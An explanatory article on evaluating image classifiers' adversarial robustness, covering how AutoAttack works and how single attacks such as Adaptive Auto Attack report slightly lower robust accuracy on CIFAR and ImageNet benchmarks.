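# Single attacks reported to outperform the AutoAttack ensemble on standard robustness benchmarks

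## What AutoAttack measures and what it means to beat it

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. With image classifiers, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four algorithms that search for such changes, and since 2020 it has been the usual test of how well a classifier resists them. Many published defences had turned out to be much weaker than their inventors believed, often because they had not been tested with a properly tuned attack, so Croce and Hein (2020) assembled AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Several research groups have since reported that their own attacks leave fewer images correctly classified than AutoAttack does, or match it with much less computation. Many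 of these are called single attacks because they use one search procedure instead of four.

### Robust accuracy and its upper bounds

Let $x$ be an image that a classifier correctly assigns to class $y$. The classifier gives each of $K$ classes a raw score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The attacker may replace $x$ with any valid image $x'$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of it, called the perturbation budget, and succeeds if the classifier predicts any class other than $y$ for $x'$. Distance usually means the largest change to any pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), but some tests use Euclidean distance ($\ell_2$).

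The budgets, written $\epsilon$, are set by convention. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) set up a public leaderboard of robust models and fixed $\epsilon$ at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and at 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Image files store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by up to eight steps.

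A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so for models of realistic size, evaluators run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly.

An attack's successes and failures do not carry the same weight. If the attack finds a perturbed image that fools the model, anyone can feed that image to the model and confirm it. If the attack finds nothing, a perturbation that it never tried may still exist. Errors therefore run in one direction only:

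$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy under any attack}.$$

The robust accuracy measured by an attack is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, so the lower of two correctly computed figures for the same model and images is at least as close to the true value. Further searching can lower the estimate but never raise it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use this in *Adversarial Frontiers* to save computation. If an attack that needs little compute already puts a new defence below an established one that has faced the full test, further queries cannot reverse the order, so the evaluator can stop.

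Some attack papers aim to approach the "lower bound of robustness", meaning the lowest robust accuracy that any attack could reach. This is the model's true robust accuracy, which attacks approach from above. A lower bound in the strict sense comes from certified methods, which prove that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction on a given image. Croce and colleagues leave these methods out of RobustBench because certified figures often fall far below a model's real robustness, especially when the model wasn't trained for certification.

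### Gradient steps and the losses they raise

Most attacks, including two of AutoAttack's four, descend from projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a loss $L$ that grows as the model gets closer to an error, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, takes a step that raises it, and pulls the result back into the allowed region. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm the update is

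$$x^{(k+1)} = P\!\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $P$ is the projection, which clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and to the valid range. One iteration costs one forward pass through the network and one backward pass.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, the one that most classifiers minimise in training. With logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ and probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, the loss and its gradient are

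$$\mathrm{CE} = -z_y + \log\sum_{j} e^{z_j}, \qquad \nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

When the model is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and all the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the gradient has a small weight. Multiplying all the logits by a large positive constant can produce this confidence without making the model any harder to fool, because it never changes which class ranks first.

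Two other losses work on the logits directly. The margin loss, often called the CW loss after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct one:

$$\mathrm{Margin} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y .$$

It is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides this margin by another difference of logits. If $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ order the classes from the highest logit down,

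$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\mathrm{Margin}}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}} .$$

Multiplying all the logits by a constant multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by that same constant, so the loss doesn't change. Suppose a four-class model gives an image the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The table shows the three losses for these logits and for the same logits multiplied by 10 and by 100.

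| Logits | Weight $p_y - 1$ in the cross-entropy gradient | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | −0.14 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 50, 30, 10, 0 | about −2 × 10⁻⁹ | −20 | −0.5 |
| 500, 300, 100, 0 | about −10⁻⁸⁷ | −200 | −0.5 |

The classifiers in all three rows make identical decisions. In the last row, the weight is far below the smallest positive number that single-precision arithmetic can hold, about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores it as zero. The logit gradients are a hundred times larger there, but multiplying them by that weight still gives zero. A tiny gradient would do little harm because the update uses only its sign, but a zero gradient gives PGD no direction to move in.

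Croce and Hein found the same thing in a real defence, a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. Its gradient was zero at almost every coordinate and PGD had almost no effect, but the attack worked once they divided the logits by a constant. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are a poor guide to adversarial examples.

The choice of loss mattered more in their tests than the choice of step size. Averaged over 43 models, the best version of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy left 54.84% of images correctly classified. Their improved search procedure, described below, lowered that to 54.00%, and replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered it further to 48.53%. The margin loss was nearly as good on average, at 49.46%, but on individual models it was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Some of the 43 models have severe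 gradient masking, which presumably accounts for much of the difference between these averages, so the benefit is probably smaller on models without it.

### The four components

AutoAttack first runs Auto-PGD (APGD) once, for 100 iterations, with the cross-entropy loss. APGD adds momentum from the previous step to the PGD step and sets the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of iterations. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, wide enough to cross the whole allowed region. At fixed checkpoints (after iterations 22, 41, 57 and so on), it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if it left the step size unchanged at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found.

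The second component is APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\text{Targeted DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})/2} .$$

The denominator has to change because the old one would make the loss equal −1 wherever the correct class ranks first and the target third, leaving the attack no gradient to follow. This component makes nine runs of 100 iterations, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unperturbed image. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 99 on CIFAR-100 and 9 of 999 on ImageNet, so a later attack has more room to choose different targets on those two datasets.

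The third component is the targeted version of the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), again with nine target classes and 100 iterations for each. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction by treating the boundary between the correct class and the target as locally flat and moving towards it. The attack succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget. The fourth component, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the model. AutoAttack includes it in case gradient masking causes the gradient-based attacks to fail.

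An image that withstands every attack goes through 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 further queries. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model and dataset.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if at least one of its four attacks breaks it, and robust accuracy is the share of images that none of them breaks. RobustBench saves computation by running the attacks in sequence and passing on only the images not yet broken, so the length of a run depends heavily on how robust the model is. Robust accuracy can be lower under the ensemble than under its strongest single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images. Four of the defences that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 show how much this gap varies. The figures are percentages of test images still correctly classified.

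| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Atzmon and colleagues (2019) | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Wang and Zhang (2019) | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Xiao and colleagues (2020) | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

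On the last model, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack, the weakest component on the first model, did better than every gradient method. The first row is more typical of models that owe their robustness to adversarial training, meaning training on adversarial examples. On that row's model, the targeted DLR component alone came within 0.01 points of the whole ensemble, and it came within 0.1 points on 14 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255. On adversarially trained models, beating AutoAttack in practice means beating one APGD variant with nine targets, because the other three components add almost nothing. *Less Is More?*, a study by Melis, Scionis and colleagues that isolates each component's effect, remarks that researchers have paid little attention to how much each one contributes.

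### A minimal test that became the default

Croce and Hein wrote that AutoAttack should become "the minimal test for any new defense" because it does well on all sorts of models without tuning and with modest computation. They did not present it as the strongest attack possible. Their evidence was that, on 48 of 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the defense's original paper had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight.

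The one exception is of some interest here. For a model by Qin and colleagues (2019), AutoAttack left 52.84% of images correct, and the original paper had reported 52.81%. That lower figure came from a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. So on the face of it one attack with enough restarts had already edged past AutoAttack in the paper that introduced it, by 0.03 points. (Some of the original papers measured only a subset of the test images, so a difference that small may mean nothing.)

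RobustBench then made AutoAttack its standard evaluation. It admits only classifiers that are deterministic, have usable gradients and run no optimisation loop at prediction time, because standard attacks are unreliable on other classifiers. It also accepts outside evaluations, and lists the lower robust accuracy when another attack does better than AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues committed to replacing AutoAttack if a standardised attack with no parameters to tune consistently outperformed it on a wide set of models at a similar computational cost.

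AutoAttack was still the standard robustness evaluation in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), a paper on a new kind of robust network, calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as the evaluation researchers widely consider most reliable. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) rank fast adversarial training methods by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues want to replace it but still call it the de facto standard. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), who built an attack for a type of defence that AutoAttack misjudges, call it the de facto gold standard in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*.

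Some reported AutoAttack figures, however, come from a reduced version. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40 and uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images. The paper discloses this and acknowledges that the reduced attack will miss some borderline images. A slightly stronger attack gains its advantage on exactly those images, so beating a reduced AutoAttack is much weaker evidence than beating the standard one.

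### Three ways to beat it

The simplest claim to beat AutoAttack is that a new attack gives a lower robust accuracy on the same model, images and perturbation budget. The gap is AutoAttack's figure minus the new one. Because both figures are upper bounds on the model's true robust accuracy, a positive gap proves that AutoAttack overestimated it by at least that much. Both attacks may have missed further adversarial examples, and the gap doesn't limit how many.

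A second claim is that the new attack reaches about the same accuracy with fewer forward and backward passes. This can be very useful to someone with hundreds of models to test, but it doesn't show that AutoAttack's figures are wrong. If anything, it supports them a little, since a different search gave about the same result. The reduction also depends on how one counts passes, because AutoAttack uses far more of them on a model that still classifies most images correctly under attack than on one that its first component causes to misclassify them.

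An attack may also break images that AutoAttack missed, even if it breaks fewer images overall. Suppose that AutoAttack leaves 500 of 1,000 test images correctly classified and a new attack leaves 505, but the new attack breaks 8 of the 500 that AutoAttack left. The gap is −0.5 points, yet only 492 images withstood both attacks, so the true robust accuracy is at most 49.2% and AutoAttack's estimate was at least 0.8 points too high. AutoAttack's own components complemented each other in this way on Wang and Zhang's model in the table above. FAB had the lowest individual robust accuracy, 29.10%, but the other three components broke a further 2.17% of the test images. The number of images that withstand both attacks is therefore more informative about AutoAttack's accuracy than the gap is, but it can't be worked out from a paper that reports only totals.

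One of these three claims is often true without the others, so "outperforms AutoAttack" needs to be explained each time it is used. To replace AutoAttack under RobustBench's condition, an attack must satisfy the first claim consistently across models with roughly equal compute, so lower robust accuracy on a few models is not enough.

The comparisons above assume a single fixed perturbation budget, and the ranking can change when attacks are compared across many budgets. Scionis and colleagues measured robust accuracy over the whole range of perturbation sizes, with ensembles of up to 12,000 queries. By that measure, their largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 models in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. At the standard budgets, it did so on only 5 of the 13 and was 0.2 points weaker on average. They point out that their method optimises for the full range, so the fixed-budget comparison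 favours AutoAttack.

### When an attack is single

A "single attack" usually involves several runs on each image. Restarts repeat the attack from different random starting points, while a multi-targeted attack repeats it towards one wrong class after another. In both cases, the image counts as broken if any run succeeds, which is also how AutoAttack combines its components. A multi-targeted attack is therefore an ensemble whose members differ only in their target. The PGD variant that produced the 52.81% figure made 180 attempts on each image, for a total of up to 36,000 iterations.

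Restarts can make an attack much stronger. On the model by Xiao and colleagues, robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues lowered it to 7.40% by running Square Attack, which AutoAttack already includes, with 30 restarts instead of one. Scionis and colleagues explicitly treat restarts and targeted runs as parts of an ensemble and use an automatic procedure to divide the queries among all the parts. In their 12,000-query ensemble for $\ell_\infty$, 8,800 queries went to restarts and targeted runs and 3,200 to the basic attacks.

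The term "single attack" is probably most useful if it means an attack with one update rule and one loss, however many starting points and targets it uses. The label then describes the attack's design but not its compute, which has to be measured by counting passes. Some cases are still unclear under this definition, such as an attack that switches losses halfway through a run.

Searched ensembles fall outside the definition. These are combinations of several different attacks that a program has selected. Composite Adversarial Attacks, which Mao and colleagues published in 2021, uses an evolutionary algorithm to build a chain in which each attack starts from the output of the one before. AutoAE, by Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, runs its attacks separately, as AutoAttack does, and keeps the best result for each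 image. It begins with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds whichever attack and number of iterations gives the largest rise in success rate per iteration spent:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{Q(\text{ensemble with the addition}) - Q(\text{ensemble})}{\text{iterations added}},$$

where $Q$ is the share of images broken. The candidates are AutoAttack's own components.

Liu and colleagues built one such ensemble for each of two norms, using a single CIFAR-10 model for each, and applied them unchanged to 45 leading defences from RobustBench. They matched or beat AutoAttack and Composite Adversarial Attacks in all cases but one. This is good evidence that AutoAttack's particular mixture of attacks and iterations was not the best available. AutoAE does not address whether one update rule with one loss can replace a mixture. Like Croce and Hein, Liu and colleagues present their ensemble not as the ultimate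 attack but as a minimal test.

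## Adaptive Auto Attack: learning where to start and which images to drop

Adaptive Auto Attack (A3) is a single attack in that it uses one update rule and one loss, but it depends heavily on restarts. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reported that A3 left fewer images correctly classified than AutoAttack on all 47 models in its main experiment. (This is a different Liu from the one who built AutoAE.) A separate 2021 tool that searches for attacks tailored to a particular defence is also called A3.

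The gradient steps are ordinary ones. A3 runs PGD on the margin loss, and within a restart of $N$ iterations the step size falls from $\epsilon$ towards zero along a cosine curve:

$$\eta^{(t)} = \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{N}\right).$$

A3 adds a method for choosing where each restart begins and a rule for dropping some images. Both use the results of earlier restarts on the whole test set, so an image tested alone would gain little from either.

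### Starting points that differ in the output

PGD usually restarts from the original image plus uniform random noise. In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) showed that this noise changes every pixel but hardly moves the logits, so twenty restarts may all begin with nearly the same logits. They proposed output-diversified initialisation (ODI), which picks a random direction in logit space and perturbs the image to move its logits in that direction before the attack begins.

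Let $z(x)$ be the list of $K$ logits for an image $x$. ODI draws a list $w$ of $K$ weights, each uniformly between −1 and 1, and takes a few steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\!\left(x^{(k)} + \eta_0\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x\!\left(w^{\top} z(x^{(k)})\right)\right).$$

This is the PGD update with a different objective. A positive weight favours raising the logit of its class, and a negative weight favours lowering it. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, because the update uses only the sign of the gradient. Two such steps are usually enough, and then the ordinary attack begins. The next restart draws new weights.

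On a robust CIFAR-10 model, the average distance between the logits of two starting points was 6.41 with ODI and 0.38 with uniform noise. Running PGD for the same number of steps gave 0.43, so the variety comes from the random directions, not the extra gradient steps.

To keep computation equal when testing ODI, Tashiro and colleagues removed two steps from each PGD run to offset the initialisation. With 20 restarts, ODI lowered robust accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and from 43.5% to 42.3% on an ImageNet model. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, it lowered accuracy only from 90.31% to 90.21%. They suspect that the MNIST network is less non-linear, which would mean that pixel noise already produces fairly varied outputs.

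ODI with PGD needed 400 steps per image to reach that 44.45%, while an older, carefully tuned PGD attack used 180,000 to reach 44.51%. A longer version of ODI with PGD reached 44.00% in 3,000 steps, compared with 44.03% for an older multi-targeted attack that also used 180,000. A good starting point can evidently save an attack a great many iterations.

### Successful directions are not random

ODI draws its weights the same way for every model. Liu and colleagues suspected this was wasteful, and checked by running ODI with 50 restarts on 11 CIFAR-10 models. Each restart had seven initialisation steps and 30 attack iterations. They averaged the weights from the runs that fooled the model. If the starting direction made no difference to success, every average would be close to zero.

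The *Supplementary Material for “Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack”* (2022) gives the averages for 12 models and sorts the successful runs by the wrong class the model predicted. Wrong classes are ranked by their logits on the unperturbed image, so the top-ranked one has the highest logit after the correct class. The table shows six of the models, with Liu and colleagues' short names for the defences.

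| Defence | Fooled into top-ranked wrong class: weight on that class | Weight on true class | Fooled into second-ranked wrong class: weight on that class | Weight on true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Proxy | 0.19 | −0.05 | 0.49 | −0.18 |
| MMA | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.51 | −0.06 |
| Feature Scatter | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Interpolation | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
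| Regularization | −0.09 | 0.23 | −0.12 | 0.15 |

On AWP and Proxy, as on most models Liu and colleagues tested, successful starts raise the logit of the class that the model ends up predicting and, more weakly, lower the logit of the true class. This is expected, since such starts move the image towards the error from the beginning.

On Interpolation, successful starts raise both logits. More surprisingly, on Regularization they raise the correct logit and lower the eventual wrong one, changes the attack then has to reverse. Liu and colleagues attribute these results to gradient masking. If the gradients around the original image are misleading, an attack may do better from a point further inside the correct region. They did not test this explanation directly.

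The evidence for a bias on the true class is weaker than their summary suggests. They list MMA among the models where both weights are positive, but its true-class average is positive for five of the nine possible wrong classes and negative for the other four. On the eight models with the expected pattern, the true-class average is between −0.07 and 0.09 when the attack ends in the top-ranked wrong class. The bias towards the predicted wrong class is much clearer. On those eight models, it is between 0.40 and 0.54 when the attack ends in the second-ranked wrong class, but only between 0.01 and 0.29 when it ends in the top-ranked one. Many images in the latter group are probably so easy to break that almost any starting point works.

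### From recorded directions to a new one

Adaptive direction initialisation (ADI), the first half of A3, turns these biases into a rule. The first restart uses random weights, exactly as ODI does. A3 collects the weights from every successful run in a set $W$, adds them up class by class, and keeps only the sign of each total:

$$\kappa_c = \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\sum_{w \in W} w_c\right).$$

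For later restarts it builds a new list of weights $w^a$. The weight of the true class $y$ leans towards the recorded sign:

$$w^a_y \sim \begin{cases} U(-0.5,\,0.1) & \text{if } \kappa_y < 0,\\ U(-0.1,\,0.5) & \text{if } \kappa_y > 0,\end{cases}$$

where $U$ means a uniform draw from the range. This agrees with the recorded sign five times in six. A3 then picks one other class at random and gives it a weight of 0.8 or −0.8, whichever matches that class's sign. Liu and colleagues found that the exact size of this weight hardly mattered. All the remaining classes get fresh random weights between −1 and 1, to keep the starting points varied.

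Suppose there are four classes, and the first restart has broken three images of cats. The numbers here are invented.

| | Cat (true class) | Dog | Deer | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in first success | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Weights in second success | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weights in third success | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| Sum | −0.9 | 1.1 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Sign | − | + | + | − |
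| Rule for the next start | from −0.5 to 0.1 | 0.8 | from −1 to 1 | from −1 to 1 |
| New weights | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

A fourth cat image has survived so far, and for its next restart A3 happens to pick dog as the class that must follow its sign. If the image's logits are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the weighted sum is −1.5 + 2.4 + 0.4 − 0 = 1.3, and the initialisation steps try to increase it. If they shift the logits to 4.2, 3.9, 1.3 and −0.1, the sum rises to 2.4 and the margin loss goes from −2 to −0.3, so PGD starts close to an error. Had A3 picked frog instead, it would have used −0.8 and moved the image away from frog, so the chosen class is not always a target.

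Most of the new direction is still random, because the rule governs only two of the ten weights on CIFAR-10 and two of the hundred on CIFAR-100. The recorded sign is also not always informative. Attacks succeed on roughly 2,700 CIFAR-10 images for a typical model in the experiment. A weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.58, so the average of 2,700 such weights differs from zero by about 0.01 by chance. A true bias of −0.05 would give the right sign almost every time, but when the bias is nearly zero, the sign is close to random.

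Much of the bias in the formula's sums could also cancel out when the test images belong to different classes, as they always do in practice. Dog, for example, is then the true class for some images and a wrong class for others, and its sum mixes the runs that ended in dog with the far more numerous runs that ended in other classes. The supplementary averages avoid this by sorting the wrong classes by rank, but the formula doesn't specify this sorting.

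### Dropping the images least likely to fall

The other half of A3, online statistics-based discarding, selects which images to keep attacking. Most attacks give every surviving image the same number of iterations, including images that no attack is going to break. Liu and colleagues wanted to use those iterations on images that an attack might still break.

They first checked whether they could use the loss to identify images the attack was unlikely to break. They ran ODI on five models for up to 2,000 iterations per image, and called an image easy if the attack succeeded within that limit and hard if it didn't. Then they repeated the attack and tracked how the easy images ranked by margin loss. After 100 iterations the easy images ranked within the top 60%, and as the attack went on they moved up into the top 5% or even the top 0.1%. The attack could therefore drop images near the bottom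 of the ranking and lose few successes.

At the start of each restart, A3 sorts the images by loss and drops those with the lowest values. The share dropped in restart $r$ and the number of attack iterations for each remaining image both grow linearly at first:

$$\text{share dropped} = \phi + r\iota, \qquad \text{iterations} = \gamma + r\nu .$$

In the main experiment, $\phi$ was 0, $\iota$ was 0.1, $\gamma$ was 25 and $\nu$ was 5. The number of iterations per restart stops growing at 50. Once the share of images dropped reaches 90%, it rises in smaller steps of 3.5 percentage points, up to 97%. Each restart also includes seven initialisation steps in addition to its iterations.

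| Restart $r$ | Share of images dropped | Attack iterations for each remaining image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25 |
| 1 | 10% | 30 |
| 2 | 20% | 35 |
| 3 | 30% | 40 |
| 4 | 40% | 45 |
| 5 | 50% | 50 |
| 6 to 9 | 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% | 50 |
| 10 | 93.5% | 50 |
| 11 | 97% | 50 |

An image that ranks in the lowest tenth after the first restart gets only 32 gradient steps, while one that stays near the top without being successfully attacked has had 609 by the end of restart 11.

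A dropped image counts as correctly classified, so the robust accuracy A3 reports is still a valid upper bound. The risk of dropping an image that later attempts would have broken is greatest on models with gradient masking, where a low loss may only mean that the attack is stuck. Liu and colleagues' check can't rule this out, because they defined a hard image as one that ODI had failed to break.

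### Lower robust accuracy on 47 models out of 47

The main experiment used the same A3 settings on 35 CIFAR-10 models and 12 CIFAR-100 models. Every model's robust accuracy was lower under A3 than under AutoAttack, by 0.1 points on average. By Liu and colleagues' count, A3 needed about a tenth as many forward passes and a fifth as many backward passes. The gap in accuracy was between 0.02 and 0.16 points on 41 of the models and at least 0.22 points on the other six, which the table lists with three more typical models. PGD and ODI had 100 iterations per image, in four restarts.

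| Defence (CIFAR-10) | No attack | PGD | ODI | AutoAttack | A3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 88.25 | 60.55 | 60.23 | 60.04 | 59.98 | 0.06 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 54.02 | 53.31 | 53.08 | 53.01 | 0.07 |
| Pre-training | 87.11 | 56.43 | 55.32 | 54.92 | 54.76 | 0.16 |
| MMA | 84.36 | 47.78 | 42.42 | 41.51 | 41.27 | 0.24 |
| CNL | 81.30 | 40.26 | 40.23 | 40.22 | 39.83 | 0.39 |
| Feature Scatter | 89.98 | 54.63 | 42.91 | 36.62 | 36.31 | 0.31 |
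| Interpolation | 90.25 | 66.72 | 49.35 | 36.45 | 36.21 | 0.24 |
| Sensible | 91.51 | 56.04 | 43.15 | 34.22 | 34.00 | 0.22 |
| Regularization | 90.84 | 52.77 | 19.73 | 1.35 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Liu and colleagues report the Feature Scatter gap as 0.33, but the two accuracies they list for it differ by 0.31. The other 46 gaps match the accuracies listed beside them.

Weaker attacks do badly on most of the six models with larger gaps. On Regularization, plain PGD left 52.77% of images correctly classified, while A3 left less than 1%. CNL is the network by Atzmon and colleagues whose gradient under cross-entropy was zero almost everywhere. The margin loss avoids that problem, which is presumably why even plain PGD came close to AutoAttack on CNL. Without these six models, the average gap falls from 0.12 points to 0.09.

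Both attacks have random elements, and the paper reports no repeated runs, so a single gap of 0.02 points could be chance. But if the two attacks were equally strong, A3 would have lost about half of the 47 comparisons, and it won all of them. This is very strong evidence that A3, as Liu and colleagues ran it, is slightly stronger on models of this kind.

Two of the ODI figures in the same experiment look doubtful. They show plain ODI beating AutoAttack on the model by Carmon and colleagues, 59.44% to 59.53%, and on a defence called Geometry, 59.59% to 59.64%. But in a separate test with 150 iterations, ODI left 59.80% and 59.91% on these two models. More iterations should have helped, as they did on the other nine models in both tests. These two entries are therefore not a sound basis for concluding that ODI alone had already outperformed AutoAttack.

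A3's advantage is smaller outside the main experiment. The supplementary material adds 13 defended models for ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, eight of them tested under the $\ell_2$ norm. A3 reached lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 12 and tied on the other, an ImageNet model with 29.62% robust accuracy under both attacks. The median gap was 0.02 percentage points, equivalent to one of the 5,000 ImageNet images used. Liu and colleagues' statement that A3 achieves lower robust accuracy "in all cases" therefore holds for the 47 models in the main experiment but not for the tied ImageNet model.

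### Where the improvement comes from

To test whether the learned directions matter, Liu and colleagues compared three versions of the attack, each with 150 iterations per image: one with random directions (ODI), one with learned directions (ADI), and one with the opposite of the learned directions. On all 11 models tested, ADI beat ODI and the reversed version did worse than ODI. The improvement from ODI to ADI was only 0.10 to 0.18 points on seven of the models, but it was larger on the four where PGD had struggled most: 0.39 on Feature Scatter, 0.76 on Sensible, 2.24 on Regularization and 2.51 on Interpolation. Reversing the directions weakened the attack by 14.83 points on Regularization and 12.95 on Interpolation.

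This is good evidence that the starting direction affects the result, but weaker evidence for learning the direction afresh on each model. On most models, the learned direction raises a wrong class and lowers the true one. A fixed rule with those signs, which Liu and colleagues did not test, might have done as well on them. Learning the signs is clearly more useful on a model like Regularization, where the usual rule would point the wrong way.

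Another experiment added the two modules in turn to four existing attacks on four models, with 500 iterations per image. The table shows the results for PGD at each stage. The last row gives AutoAttack's figures for the same models, taken from the main experiment.

| Attack | RLPE | Self-adaptive | OAAT | Feature Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 60.65 | 54.29 | 51.50 | 52.98 |
| PGD with ODI | 59.74 | 53.49 | 51.13 | 38.56 |
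| PGD with ODI and ADI | 59.65 | 53.34 | 51.09 | 37.92 |
| PGD with ODI, ADI and discarding | 59.51 | 53.26 | 51.00 | 36.75 |
| AutoAttack | 59.66 | 53.33 | 51.06 | 36.62 |

Most of the improvement over PGD comes from ODI, which Tashiro and colleagues had published two years earlier. ODI accounts for 0.91 of the 1.14 points on RLPE and 14.42 of the 16.23 on Feature Scatter. Adding learned directions brings the attack to within 0.03 points of AutoAttack on the first three models, just below it on RLPE and just above it on the other two. Discarding images that look unbreakable then puts it 0.06 to 0.15 points below AutoAttack on all three, so this step provides nearly all of A3's lead on these models. On Feature Scatter, 500 iterations were not enough, and A3 needed the main experiment's longer schedule to beat AutoAttack.

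The choice of basic attack made very little difference once both modules were in place. I-FGSM, which is PGD without a random start, finished at 59.50%, 53.24%, 51.01% and 36.70% on the same four models. The exception was a multi-targeted PGD with three target classes, which ended 0.08 to 0.21 points behind the others on the first three models, although it had started slightly ahead of plain PGD on two of them.

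### The 2021 competition and a later check

A3 also placed first among 1,681 teams in a competition on white-box attacks against defence models at the computer vision conference CVPR 2021. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see inside the model and compute its gradients. *CVPR Competition 6 Summary*, an account by the participant c0ldstudy, describes an opening stage with 15 known defences and a later stage that added hidden models, at the usual budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The organisers ran every entry on their own platform and scored it by the average share of images misclassified. A3 scored 51.10% in the final stage.

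The contest is useful evidence because people other than the inventors measured the results, and because an attack tuned to the known defences would have been at a disadvantage on the hidden ones. But it ranks A3 against the other entries, and Liu and colleagues give no AutoAttack score on the competition's models, so the win isn't direct evidence about the 0.1-point gap.

There is little independent evidence on the gap itself. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, compare their attack with A3 in an appendix, but not in the main results behind their claim to have the strongest individual attack. Those results still allow an indirect check, because three of the models also appear in the A3 experiment. One is the most robust CIFAR-10 network that Liu and colleagues tested. On it, Xie and colleagues measured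 65.89% robust accuracy with AutoAttack and found that 65.82% of images withstood all 17 attacks they ran. A3's reported figure of 65.78% is lower than both.

On a CIFAR-100 network that classifies 63.56% of unperturbed images correctly, A3's 34.55% is likewise below the 34.63% that Xie and colleagues reached with two combined attacks. On the other CIFAR-100 network that both papers test, their combination reached 36.85% and A3 reached 36.86%.

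These results come from different laboratories, and the two papers report different AutoAttack figures for the 63.56% network, 34.64% and 34.68%. That 0.04-point difference is as large as A3's lead over the 17 attacks. The comparison supports Liu and colleagues' claim that A3 at least matches much larger combinations of attacks, but we can't tell from it which is stronger.

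## Margin decomposition and probability margin: changing what the attack maximizes

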